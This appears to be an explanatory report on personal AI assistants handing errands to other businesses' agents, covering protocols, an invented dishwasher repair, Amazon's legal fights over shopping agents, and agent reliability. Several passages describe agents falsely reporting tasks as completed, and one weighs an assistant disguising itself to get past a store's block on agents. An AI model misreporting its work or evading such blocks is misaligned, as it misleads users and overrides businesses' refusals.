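# Coordinating errands across AI assistants run by different businesses on different models

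## How an errand passes from a personal assistant to other companies' agents

A personal AI assistant is a program that takes requests in ordinary language and tries to carry them out. Until recently, these assistants mostly answered questions and drafted text. In 2026 Meta, Google and OpenAI all released versions that can book appointments or pay for goods, so the assistant now has to deal with shops, garages and airlines for its user. Some of those businesses have their own AI agents for dealing with customers. An errand can then pass from one company's AI to another's without the user seeing the exchange.

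Each of these products runs on a language model, a neural network that a company has trained on very large amounts of text to produce useful continuations of the text it is given. A model alone can only produce text, so developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools and running it in a loop. The model writes an instruction such as "open this page" or "submit this form", ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new text, from which it writes the next step. The loop usually stops when the model writes that the task is finished, but the model generates that statement the same way as its other text, so it can be wrong.

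An errand is something the user wants done in the world, such as a purchase, a booking or a repair. The coordinating assistant is the user's own general assistant, which hands parts of the errand to other agents and reports back. A business agent is an AI agent that a business runs, or has someone else run for it, to take requests from customers or their assistants. The agent acts for the business, which has staff, stock and legal obligations. The business also keeps a system of record, the database it treats as decisive about orders, bookings, payments and jobs.

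The business agent is separate from the system of record, but the two are easy to confuse because a customer reaches both through the same chat window. A retailer's warehouse packs boxes from entries in the database, and its agent can write "your order is confirmed" when the database holds no order.

### A broken dishwasher

In an invented example, a user's dishwasher stops draining because its pump has failed, and the user asks the assistant to get it fixed for no more than $220. The assistant must order an $85 pump from a retailer's agent and book a $120 repair with a repair firm's agent. The pump has to arrive before the technician does, or the technician will leave without fitting anything and the user will lose a $60 call-out fee.

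The two prices total $205, which leaves $15 to spare. If one visit were wasted and had to be booked again at full price, the bill would come to $265.

Neither business has any reason to know about the other. The retailer's agent handles a part number and a delivery address, and the repair firm's agent handles a fault and a time slot. Only the coordinating assistant has the requirement that the part arrive before the technician. If the technician is due on Wednesday and the delivery slips from Tuesday to Thursday, the errand fails, even though the retailer's agent can truthfully report that the order was placed and the repair firm's agent can truthfully report that the visit was booked.

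### What a handoff transfers

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind (2026), distinguishes task decomposition from delegation. Decomposition splits the errand into smaller jobs, such as "buy the pump" and "book the visit". Delegation also gives someone the authority to act on one of those jobs, responsibility for getting it done, and accountability for the outcome. The paper defines intelligent delegation as "a sequence of decisions involving task allocation" that transfers all three and includes clear roles and boundaries, clarity of intent, and some means for the parties to trust each other.

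In the dishwasher errand, authority is the permission to charge the user $85, or to commit the user to being at home on Wednesday morning. Responsibility is the repair firm's duty to send someone who can fit the pump, and accountability means having to answer for it if nobody comes. In a handoff, one agent passes another a task with its conditions and some of this authority. An assistant makes a handoff when it writes "order it, up to $85, delivery by Tuesday", but not when it only asks whether the pump is in stock.

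Practice is messier than the definition suggests. Authority can pass fairly cleanly, since a payment either falls within the user's limit or doesn't, but responsibility tends to spread across several parties. The repair firm now owes a visit, but the assistant still has to get the dishwasher fixed, and software has no money of its own to pay a refund. Tomašev and colleagues warn that unless somebody strictly defines the roles, responsibility becomes so diffuse that it is hard to tell who is morally or legally at fault.

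Clarity of intent is probably the easiest part of the definition to neglect. Suppose the assistant asks the repair firm's agent for Wednesday without giving the reason. A slot opens on Monday, and the agent moves the visit forward as a convenience, which the request didn't rule out. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations for the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without questioning them. They expect small mismatches of intent to travel further as chains of agents grow longer, because each agent simply passes the task on. The repair firm's agent might pass the job to a subcontractor's scheduling agent, which has no information about a pump.

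How much care a handoff needs depends on the task, and the paper lists many features to consider. Verifiability is how hard it is to check the outcome and how many resources the check takes. Reversibility is how far anyone can undo the effects. The pump order is fairly easy to check and undo, because the retailer's database shows whether the order exists and a customer can often cancel before dispatch. The repair is harder, because a user can't recover a morning spent waiting for a wasted visit, or tell from a running dishwasher whether the technician fitted the new pump or merely unblocked the old one. Tomašev and colleagues also include contextuality, the amount of sensitive background that a task requires. Booking the visit means giving another company's software the user's address and the times when someone will be home.

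Delegating a job adds the work of negotiation, contracts and checking. For short, predictable and unimportant jobs, according to the same paper, an agent may do better to skip these steps and act directly. Buying an $85 pump is close to being such a job. If the retailer has a working website, the assistant may gain little by talking to the retailer's agent.

### Why another company's agent is different

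Software developers already build teams of agents in which an orchestrator, an agent that plans the work, gives pieces of a job to sub-agents. The dishwasher errand has a similar structure, with one agent at the top and several below, but it differs in who controls the agents. A company running its own team chooses every model, writes every instruction, can read the log of what each sub-agent did, and can change a sub-agent that performs badly.

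The coordinating assistant has no such control over the retailer's agent. The retailer owns that agent, picked its model and wrote its instructions. OpenAI's *Businesses in ChatGPT*, a page for business owners, offers them an agent that answers from their own product and policy information under "guidelines you control", where "you" means the business. In this case the shop's agent and the shopper's ChatGPT come from the same supplier, so who instructs each agent matters more than which model it runs on. Two copies of one model can work against each other if a shop has instructed one and a shopper the other.

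In economics, the principal-agent problem arises when a principal hands a task to an agent (anyone, human or not, who acts for another) whose motives differ from the principal's own. The agent may withhold information or put its own ends first. Tomašev and colleagues think that most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda against their own users, but they expect the situation to change once agents acting for different people and organisations deal with one another, each with objectives the others do not know. A retailer's agent can serve the user poorly just by following the retailer's instructions, even if it has no defect.

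The assistant also sees only the messages that the repair firm's agent sends, so it cannot tell whether that agent called the booking system before replying or only composed a plausible reply. The DeepMind researchers note that such opacity blurs the line between incompetence and malice. Knowing which of the two it had met would help the assistant decide whether to use the firm again.

They describe four options for an agent with a task: do it alone, give it to a sub-agent whose capabilities are fully known, give it to an outside agent it already trusts, or give it to an agent it has never worked with. "Fully known" overstates what a company knows about even its own sub-agents. For the dishwasher, the assistant will probably have to use the fourth option twice, since few people buy drain pumps often enough for their assistant to build a history with the seller.

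### Four ways to reach a business

An assistant can reach a business through an agent protocol, a commerce interface, a web browser or the telephone. What it interacts with there depends on the channel.

An agent protocol is a shared set of rules for messages between agents. The best-known open one is Agent2Agent, or A2A. As the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) explains, an agent publishes an agent card, a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and send that agent tasks. Of the four channels, only an agent protocol requires an agent on each side.

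A commerce interface sends a structured order directly to a shop's ordinary software, so no second agent has to take part. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts new ChatGPT buy button and open source agentic commerce* describes an early example from 2025, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI developed with the payments company Stripe. ChatGPT sends the order details to the merchant's backend systems. The merchant can accept the order and remains responsible for delivery, returns and support. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that Instant Checkout, OpenAI's early attempt to use this design for a checkout inside ChatGPT, struggled.

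The assistant can use a web browser to open the same pages a person would, read them, fill in the fields and click the buttons. The main attraction of this channel is that the business doesn't have to build anything. The assistant can also try this without the business's consent, and several businesses have refused to allow it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, reports that United Airlines will block agents from booking tickets, that Amazon stops them from buying on its platform, and that the financial firms Schwab and JPMorgan are blocking them too.

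The assistant can phone businesses that have no online booking, which may well include a small repair firm. It speaks with a synthetic voice, works through the menus, waits on hold and talks to whoever picks up.

These channels give the assistant different kinds of evidence. A commerce interface can return a response from the merchant's own order software, which is close to the system of record. A browser shows a confirmation page, and a phone call provides a spoken commitment and perhaps a transcript. An agent protocol is the most elaborate of the four, but it may return only a statement from the business's agent. One errand can also use several channels. For example, the assistant might order the pump through a commerce interface and then have to phone the repair firm.

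### What was in use by late 2026

Most of the consumer products on the market at the end of 2026 put an agent at one end only.

| Product | Date | Channel | At the business's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Muse | Launched 8 September 2026 | Web browser; telephone in tests | A website or a person |
| Business Agents in ChatGPT | Launched 10 November 2026 | Chat inside ChatGPT | A business agent, with a human customer facing it |
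| ChatGPT Wallet | Launched 13 November 2026 | Checkout on a business's website | A website |
| Tasks in Gemini | Free, with calls to businesses, from 17 November 2026 | Telephone; web browser | A person, a phone menu or a website |
| Huawei's Celia | In use by August 2026 | Agent protocol (A2A) | An app's own agent |

Muse works mainly through the web. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that runs on a dedicated virtual machine in Meta's cloud, with its own browser. It fills out forms and negotiates, keeps working after the user closes the app, and asks before it sends an email or buys something. It can pay through Link, a Stripe service that generates a one-time card to hide the user's real card details. A second agent, Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Meta runs both agents, so involving Sentinel doesn't pass the errand to another company.

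ChatGPT Wallet solves the payment part of the same problem. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents it as a way for agents to pay without access to the user's card details and with a security check on every purchase. It was first available to Pro subscribers in the United States, through OpenAI's agents, called dots. As Constantin describes, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a fingerprint or a face scan. The approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy, and the card network then issues a token that stands in for the card. OpenAI expects some businesses' systems to obstruct these purchases, so it advises businesses to make sure that their websites don't block agents by accident and that their fraud systems learn to recognise legitimate purchases by agents.

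Google has gone furthest with phone calls. Its calling technology, Duplex, dates from 2018, and Google Research's *How Google Duplex evolved to also call businesses for you in Gemini* describes how it came to be used in Gemini, Google's assistant. The task-running feature began in May 2026 as Gemini Spark, for paying subscribers (Steele, 2026, *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses*). In September, Google tested business calls with owners of its Pixel 11 phone, who could follow a live transcript and take over at any point. On 17 November, Woodward (2026) announced in *Put Gemini to work for you* that Tasks in Gemini was free in six countries, with some new features starting in the United States.

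Woodward, a Google vice president, asked Gemini to book an early Friday service appointment for a 2019 Honda Odyssey at one of the two nearest dealerships. According to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026), Gemini found both on Google Maps, called them at the same time, waited on hold, booked a slot and added it to the calendar in under five minutes. It told the dealerships immediately that it was an AI, and businesses can opt out of such calls. Woodward chose this example, so it is weak evidence of how often the calls succeed, and he conceded that testing had not eliminated every mistake. Gemini can also shop, but it asks for confirmation before pressing "Buy", and the user can set a hard spending cap. The $220 limit in the dishwasher errand would be such a cap.

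A business may refuse to talk to an AI caller. TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* reports that businesses hung up on Meta's assistant once they realised that an AI was speaking. Meta for a while tried using human contractors instead.

OpenAI's Business Agents supply the missing agent on the business's side, but so far they chat with people. *OpenAI lets businesses claim ChatGPT profiles and launch their own agents* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a user who sees a shop in a ChatGPT answer can open its profile and chat with its agent. The agent must identify itself as AI and keep its prices accurate. To buy, the customer still goes to the brand's own website. In November 2026, OpenAI offered both agents that shop and agents that serve shoppers, but people still ordinarily made purchases on a web page.

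Huawei's Celia, the assistant in its phone operating system, is the clearest example of one agent passing an errand to another. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia and the agents inside apps. Celia can hand a long-running task to an app's agent, operate the app's screens through it, or ask it for recommendations. Tencent's WeChat is among the first large apps to connect. Users can start WeChat messages, voice calls and video calls through Celia, with authorisation required on both sides. The foundation hosts the A2A project, so it has an interest in the project's success, and its announcement gives no figures for how many tasks pass this way or how many fail.

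Celia's case is also easier than the dishwasher's, because sending a WeChat message is a small, quick job and the agent that does it belongs to an app the user already has. The foundation describes work by Google Cloud and PayPal that is closer to the dishwasher errand. They are extending A2A so that shopping agents and merchants' agents can deal with each other from product search to delivery. In such a purchase, the user's money is at stake and the assistant may be using an agent it has not dealt with before.

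## Interoperability: exchanging messages and agreeing on what they mean

Interoperability is the ability of systems from different companies to work together. People use the word for at least four conditions. In the pump order, the assistant has to be able to connect to the retailer's system. Each side has to parse the other's messages, sorting them correctly into fields such as part number and price. Both sides have to interpret the contents of those fields the same way, and the retailer has to permit the connection.

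An errand can meet some of these conditions and still fail. An assistant may reach a server that runs an older version of the protocol and be unable to parse the reply. Two agents can parse "delivery Friday" without error but work to different deadlines. A shop's website may open in any browser while its terms of use forbid AI agents. An early version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes A2A as "a common language and interaction model" for agents from different vendors. The agents mostly share a format, and whoever writes the request chooses its wording.

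### The pump order over A2A

Ghumare (2026), in the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, explains that the protocol standardises the agent card, the task, the message and the artifact, which is whatever the task produces. Its designers assumed that the agent at the other end is opaque. The assistant gets a card, a task number and a series of states, but not the other agent's model, tools, memory or plan. The retailer's agent in the dishwasher errand is opaque in this way.

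The exchange starts with the card, which the retailer puts at a fixed path on its web domain, where any client can fetch it without logging in. The card names the agent and its provider, lists its skills, and gives the addresses and login methods for sending it work. Since version 1.0, the retailer can also sign the card to help prove who published it. The assistant can also get cards from a registry or have them configured in advance. Fetching a card doesn't help the assistant find out which retailers sell drain pumps, because it needs a domain name or a registry first. Once it has the card, it reads the skills and their sample requests to decide whether the agent can take the job. Ghumare compares those samples to product copy, and retailers have a strong incentive to write them that way.

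Next the assistant picks a connection from the card, which lists the retailer's interfaces in order of preference, each with a technical format and a version number. The assistant takes the first one it supports and must state the protocol version in every request. If it leaves the version out, the server treats the request as version 0.3 rather than the latest version. An assistant that supports only 0.3 gets an error from an agent that supports only 1.0. Such mismatches are likely to continue for a while. For example, *A2A Protocol*, Vectara's documentation for its agent software, describes a version 0.3 card.

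Anyone can read the card, but sending a task normally requires authentication, so the assistant presents credentials the retailer accepts. It then sends a message: "Order one drain pump, this part number, for no more than $85, delivered by Tuesday." A message can contain text, a file, a link or structured data. The retailer's server may answer a simple question, such as whether the pump is in stock, with just a message. For the order, it creates a task, gives it an identifier and reports the task's state as the work goes on.

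The current specification has nine states. The meanings below follow Ghumare and Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a reference page for programmers. The examples are invented.

| State | Meaning | In the pump order |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The agent has acknowledged the task | The retailer's server has the request |
| Working | The agent is processing it | The agent is looking up the part |
| Input required | The agent needs more information | The address lacks an apartment number |
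| Auth required | The agent needs further credentials | The user has to log in to a store account |
| Completed | The task finished successfully | The agent reports the order as placed |
| Failed | The task ended with an error | The payment step crashed |
| Canceled | The task stopped before completion | The assistant withdrew the request |
| Rejected | The agent declined the task | The retailer doesn't ship to that address |
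| Unspecified | The state is unknown | The assistant learns nothing |

The assistant can follow these changes by asking repeatedly, keeping a connection open, or giving the retailer's server an address to send updates to. Unless the assistant asks otherwise, its first call waits until the task ends or needs something. Ghumare considers this sensible for a five-second answer and bad for a twenty-minute job. A delivery takes days, so a retailer's developers have some reason to end the task when the order is placed rather than when the pump arrives.

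The task states completed, failed, canceled and rejected are final, so the assistant can't send the task another message or cancel it. If the assistant notices after "completed" that the delivery address is wrong, it has to open a new task and ask the retailer's agent to change or cancel the order. The A2A task only records the conversation about the order, so its state and the order's state can differ from then on.

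The retailer's own agent decides when to report "completed". In Ghumare's sample server, the program passes the request to the agent, puts the agent's reply into an artifact, and then sends the state "completed" with the text "Done!" without checking the reply. This is teaching code, and a careful retailer would query its order database before reporting completion. But A2A doesn't require that check, and the assistant can't see whether the retailer made it. Google Cloud's reference defines "completed" as meaning that a task "has finished successfully", but it gives no test for success.

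### How MCP differs, and where A2A came from

Developers often mention A2A together with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024. MCP connects an agent to tools and data, such as a calendar or an order database. A tool performs a defined operation and returns the result, whereas an agent contacted over A2A decides how to do the task. An errand can involve both protocols if, for example, the retailer's agent accepts the pump order over A2A and then uses MCP to write it into the database. The assistant would see only the A2A exchange. If the retailer instead let the assistant call a "create order" tool directly, the assistant would receive the order system's response without another model in between.

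Google launched A2A in April 2025 and donated it that June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host for shared software projects. Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow joined as founding organisations. IBM merged its competing Agent Communication Protocol into A2A in August 2025. Version 1.0, the first stable specification, came out in March 2026. On 17 August 2026 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation that also hosts MCP. According to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, the Agentic AI Foundation had grown from fewer than 40 members in December 2025 to more than 250.

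The main argument for a common protocol is that it reduces integration work. The Agentic AI Foundation describes companies that had to write separate integration code for every pair of agent systems. Connecting five assistants to a thousand shops that way would take 5,000 connectors. With one protocol, each party builds its own end once, for a total of 1,005. The foundation counts more than 150 organisations that support the A2A protocol, including direct competitors. Their support makes it less likely that one vendor will control the format, but it doesn't measure how often errands between strangers' agents succeed.

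### What "completed" means at a checkout

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which lets an assistant send an order straight to a shop's software, uses the word "completed" more narrowly. Its *Checkout lifecycle* sets out five states for a checkout session. A session is "not ready for payment" while something is missing, such as a delivery choice. It becomes "ready for payment" once the shop has all it needs, and "in progress" while the payment runs. The session goes back to "ready for payment" if the payment fails, and becomes "completed" if the payment succeeds and the shop creates an order. A session that someone calls off or that expires is "canceled".

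A "completed" checkout means that the payment succeeded and an order exists, but the pump may still be on a warehouse shelf. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*, which lists Stripe, OpenAI and Meta as creators of the standard, covers shipping, delivery and refunds in a different part of the protocol, where the shop's server sends the assistant a message each time something changes. The assistant must therefore keep listening for these messages after checkout. If it reports "done" to the user at "completed" and stops listening, it will miss the delivery delay from Tuesday to Thursday that ruins the repair.

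This definition is much better than A2A's for the coordinating assistant. It ties the word to two facts recorded in the shop's software, and the response includes something the assistant can follow up on. In the version that the payments company Adyen documents, a successful completion returns an order number and a link to a confirmation page. The message still comes from the shop, but its order software produces it rather than a model.

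Google backs a rival, the Universal Commerce Protocol. Respan (2026), a software vendor, reports that it came out in January 2026 with Walmart, Target, Shopify and more than twenty other partners. It serves much the same purpose, so a shop that wants orders from every assistant has to support two commerce protocols as well as A2A.

These protocols have many backers but less evidence of actual use. ChatGPT's Instant Checkout was the first prominent use of the Agentic Commerce Protocol, and only about a dozen Shopify merchants went live with it before OpenAI retired it in March 2026, according to the payments company Eco. Respan adds that OpenAI turned instead to apps inside ChatGPT that the merchants control. The protocol is still maintained, with a new version in April 2026 and support from payment companies. The Universal Commerce Protocol has larger retailers behind it, but a list of launch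 partners shows what companies intend and is little evidence of order volume.

### Friday, a substitute part and "ready"

Agents can follow a well-defined protocol and still misunderstand ordinary words. Suppose the repair firm's agent writes that the user may cancel the visit free of charge "until Friday", and that the firm charges its $60 call-out fee after that. The user lives in California, and the firm's booking software uses UTC, the world reference time. In winter, Friday in UTC ends at 4 p.m. on Friday in California. If the user's assistant cancels at 6 p.m. that day, it meets the deadline in California time but misses the firm's by two hours. If the firm meant "until Friday" to exclude Friday, the cancellation is another day late.

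A full timestamp would remove both doubts. Google Cloud's A2A reference accepts timestamps that include the offset from UTC, but the protocol uses them in its own record-keeping fields, while the cancellation terms arrive as a sentence in a text message.

A substitute part is harder to agree on than a time, because the two sides may mean different things by "compatible." The assistant asks for a drain pump for a particular dishwasher. The retailer has run out of the maker's own pump and sends a "compatible" one for $79, which is less than the user expected. The retailer considers the order complete, but the pump has a different electrical connector and the technician can't fit it.

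The Agentic Commerce Protocol partly prevents this. According to its documentation, a request to open a checkout lists each product by identifier and quantity, so the shop's software doesn't have to interpret a loose phrase like "drain pump". Whoever chooses the identifier still has to choose the right one. If the assistant picks the wrong listing, the shop will process the order as usual and send the wrong pump.

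"Ready" may be the worst of the three. Suppose the firm has taken the dishwasher to its workshop, and its agent writes, "Your dishwasher is ready." This could mean that the technician fitted the pump and ran a full wash, that he fitted it but tested nothing, or that the firm has given up on the repair and the machine can be collected. The commerce protocol defines "ready for payment" exactly, but neither it nor A2A defines "ready" for a repair.

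Language models can make such misunderstandings harder to notice. Conventional software usually stops with an error when it receives an unfamiliar value, but a model tends to choose a likely interpretation and continue, so the mistake may surface only when the technician arrives with the wrong part. The same flexibility lets an agent ask what "ready" means before acting on it, and A2A has an "input required" state for this. However, the agent will use that state only if it detects that the word is ambiguous.

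### An older attempt to fix the meaning of messages

In the early 1990s, researchers working on this problem designed KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language. A standards body called the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents later produced a successor, FIPA-ACL. Both languages treat sending a message as an action, such as asking, telling or promising, so each message begins with a performative, a label for the kind of action. Under FIPA-ACL, the assistant would send a "request" to ship the pump, and the retailer's agent would reply "agree" or "refuse". If it agreed, it would later send an "inform" if it succeeded or a "failure" if it tried but could not.

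FIPA-ACL went further and formally defined each label in terms of the sender's beliefs and intentions. For instance, to "inform" another agent of something, the sender must believe it and intend the receiver to come to believe it too. That would rule out a retailer's agent writing "order placed" without grounds.

Nobody outside the retailer can tell whether its agent meets the condition. The assistant sees a message labeled "inform", and an agent that made the claim up would attach the same label. If the sender is a language model, it isn't even clear what would count as believing the claim.

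The labels also don't define the terms in a message. Knowing that "ready" is a statement and not a question doesn't help the assistant decide whether to send the user to the workshop. Both languages have a field in which the sender can name an ontology, a shared list of terms with agreed definitions, and that list would need an entry for "ready". Writing such a list is feasible for one industry with a few large firms, but getting every retailer and repair shop to adopt the same one and use it consistently is much harder.

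### Writing the terms into the handoff

A more recent proposal has the sender state the terms of each job, rather than defining what words mean in general. In *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, Prakash (2026) criticises current protocols because they delegate on the principle of "send task, hope for the best". He adds a delegation contract to the request, with an objective, success criteria, a budget, safety constraints, a deadline, a limit on how many times agents may pass the job on, and a failure policy.

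For the pump, the objective might be to order one unit of a given part number. The criteria could include "no substitutes" and "delivered to the home address". The deadline is a full timestamp, so Tuesday at 6 p.m. in California becomes Wednesday at 02:00 UTC and nobody has to interpret "Tuesday". The limit on delegating the job would matter more for the repair, where the firm might use a subcontractor.

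The failure policy determines what happens when a result breaks the contract. Under "fail closed", the sender's software rejects the result and returns an error with the output attached. Under "fail open", it accepts the result and logs the violation. In Prakash's example, an agent is allowed 6,000 tokens (the small units of text AI companies use to meter their models) to summarise a report but uses 8,200. The sender's software flags the violation, and the sender can read the summary anyway, override the rule, or try a cheaper agent.

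That works for a summary, which the sender can throw away, but less well for a purchase, because the check happens when the result comes back. If the retailer's agent has already bought a $95 pump, rejecting its report doesn't return the money. The five-cent budget in the example covers only the cost of running the model, so an $85 cap on the pump's price would need its own field.

Prakash also replaces vague error messages with typed failures. The agent returns one of seven categories: runtime, transport, policy, capability, quality, identity or session. It also gives a severity level and indicates whether a retry makes sense. After a transport failure (a broken connection), the sender waits and tries again. After a capability failure, it tries a different agent. A breach of contract counts as a policy failure, which the sender should escalate rather than retry. A2A defines specific errors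 for misuse of the protocol, such as trying to cancel a finished task, but a task that fails for any other reason is only marked "failed", with whatever explanation the other agent attaches.

For errands, the rule on retries needs care. If the connection breaks after the retailer has taken the order but before the confirmation arrives, an assistant that simply retries will buy a second pump. It would first have to check for an existing order, or use a system that recognises the repeated request as the same one.

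The main weakness, which Prakash acknowledges, is that the success criteria are free text, so the other agent's model still has to interpret "no substitutes", just as it did in the original message. He suggests a formal language for criteria that software could test, such as word counts and required fields. This would work well for "the order total is at most $85" but not for "the dishwasher drains properly", because software couldn't check that from any field in a message.

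Adoption is another obstacle, because an agent that doesn't support the contract ignores it and processes the task as usual. An agent that does support it can still misreport what it has spent. Prakash found that a contract adds 525 bytes to each message and that each check takes less than a millionth of a second. His other experiments examine how agents' inflated claims about their own quality distort the choice between them. He did not test whether contracts reduce misunderstandings, so that benefit is plausible but unproven.

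### Is a shared protocol enough?

An optimist might argue that once businesses adopt the same protocol, an assistant can run errands with any of them. On this view, agents that share a protocol can connect and parse each other's messages, agents that can parse the messages agree on what they mean, and this agreement lets the assistant act on the reports it receives.

The claim about connecting and parsing is close to true. Differences between versions cause problems, but a retailer can solve them by listing both a 1.0 and a 0.3 interface on its card. The protocol's backers need only this claim for their case about integration costs.

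Assistants that can parse each other's messages agree on what they mean only where someone has written a definition and both sides follow it. The checkout state "completed" meets that condition, but "Friday", "compatible" and "ready" do not, and they appear in the parts of an errand where money is lost. Standards bodies could define more terms over time. Purchase terms are a good candidate because shops already keep similar records of items, prices and payments. Repairs vary much more, and "fixed" may mean something different for each fault.

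An agent can send a false report even when both sides agree on what its terms mean. For example, both sides may accept that "completed" means the payment succeeded and an order exists, but the retailer's agent can still send "completed" when its database has no order. The shared definition does make the report specific enough for the assistant to check, given access to the right evidence.

The remaining assumption is that businesses will give the assistant access. Adopting a protocol for chosen partners doesn't commit a company to serving every assistant, and some large companies have decided against it.

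### Businesses that refuse outside agents

Amazon is the most important of them. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* reports that in August 2025 Amazon updated its robots.txt, the file that tells automated visitors which pages to avoid, to exclude bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The file is only a request, and Amazon has used technical blocks and the courts against agents that ignore it.

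The court case concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with a built-in assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet launched, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use Amazon's store. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's analysis, *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to give Comet's requests an identifying label, which Amazon could have used to recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending trial, to keep the assistant out. The Ninth Circuit appeals court put the order on hold within days.

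On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's own machine. Its assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The judges held that the user accesses Amazon's computers and the assistant is a tool, because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. They wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place.

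Retail Insight Network notes that the judges confined the ruling to the facts before them and set no general rule for AI agents. Amazon can still enforce its terms of service, which are a contract with its customers. On 20 September it blocked Meta's Muse, after Meta had refused a request to remove Amazon from the product. People who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent was violating the Conditions of Use. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, accusing it of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, observes that both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law. The Perplexity case is now back in the district court, which has not issued a final judgment on whether Comet may shop at Amazon.

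Muse may also be in a weaker legal position than Comet. Its browser runs in Meta's cloud, so Meta's computers contact Amazon's directly. A central reason Perplexity won was that its computers did not. No court has yet ruled on a cloud-based design like Muse's.

Amazon's stated reasons are partly about safety. It objects that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had already said in its launch announcement that the agent can't see passwords or payment methods. Amazon also argues that outside shopping services should operate openly and accept a business's choice not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. This is a reasonable principle, but a business can't apply it to an assistant that hides what it is.

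Amazon also has a commercial motive. Perplexity's blog accuses it of caring more about showing customers advertisements and sponsored results than about making shopping easy (quoted in Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Perplexity has an obvious interest in saying so, but *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) offers a similar explanation. Amazon sells its shoppers' attention to advertisers and suggests extra purchases, and an agent that goes straight to the pump bypasses both. Shopify, whose software runs other companies' shops, welcomed Muse. Amazon doesn't object to automated shopping as such. It has tested Buy For Me, a feature that buys goods from other companies' websites for people using Amazon's app.

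If Amazon is the only seller with the pump in stock for Tuesday, an assistant that respects the block has to tell the user and leave the purchase to them. An assistant that disguises itself as an ordinary browser might get the order through, but the account belongs to the user, who accepted Amazon's conditions. The reasoning that the user is the one accessing the store helped Perplexity, but it could also make the user responsible for breaching those conditions.

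## Reliability: different failure rates and false reports of success

A business that admits outside assistants may still have an agent that sometimes fails. An agent's reliability covers three properties that vary separately. The success rate is the share of tasks the agent completes. Consistency is how often it gets the same result when it repeats a task. Truthfulness about failure is how often it reports its failures.

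Suppose the agents of two repair firms, Ace and Bolt, each book 80 out of 100 visits correctly. Ace's agent fails only on weekend visits, and on all of them, so an assistant that detects the pattern can ask for a weekday. Bolt's agent fails at random, so choosing a different day doesn't help. But Ace's agent reports all 20 of its failed bookings as confirmed, and its customers wait at home for a technician who isn't coming. These are false successes, meaning that the agent reported a task as done when the system of record or the world shows that it wasn't. Bolt's 20 failures are honest failures because its agent reports them as failed or unfinished, so its customers call another firm.

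### Three agents in a row

Suppose the dishwasher errand depends on three agents. The retailer's agent places the pump order correctly 95% of the time, the repair firm's agent books the right visit 90% of the time, and a subcontractor's scheduling agent sends a technician 80% of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three succeed is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or 0.684. The errand would then fail almost one time in three, even though each agent might look acceptable alone.

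In practice, failures are rarely independent. An address with a missing apartment number could cause all three agents to fail on the same errand. For the same individual failure rates, more overlap means that fewer errands fail. At best, the retailer's agent and the repair firm's agent fail only on errands where the scheduling agent also fails, and 80% of errands succeed. At worst, no two agents fail on the same errand, so the failure rates add up to 35% and only 65% of errands succeed.

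Improving the weakest agent helps most. Raising the scheduling agent's success rate from 0.80 to 0.90 would raise the independent estimate to 0.77, while making the retailer's agent perfect would raise it only to 0.72. Partial failure can also be worse than total failure. If only the scheduling agent fails, the user has bought an $85 pump and spent Wednesday morning at home for nothing, whereas they lose only some time if all three agents fail.

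Measured success rates depend heavily on the task, and recent models still fail at hard service work about half the time. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a running comparison of models, lists a best score of 51.3% on τ³-Banking, which tests agents on multi-step banking requests. Qwen3.8 Max holds that score, with Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 less than a point behind.

### One success or eight in a row

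The usual measure of consistency comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated customer-service conversations. One language model plays a customer with private instructions. The agent being tested must follow a written policy and has tools to read and change a shop's or airline's database. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchanges are possible, the customer will accept whichever saves more money. At the end, software compares the database with the only correct final state, so an agent that wrongly says it completed the return still fails the task.

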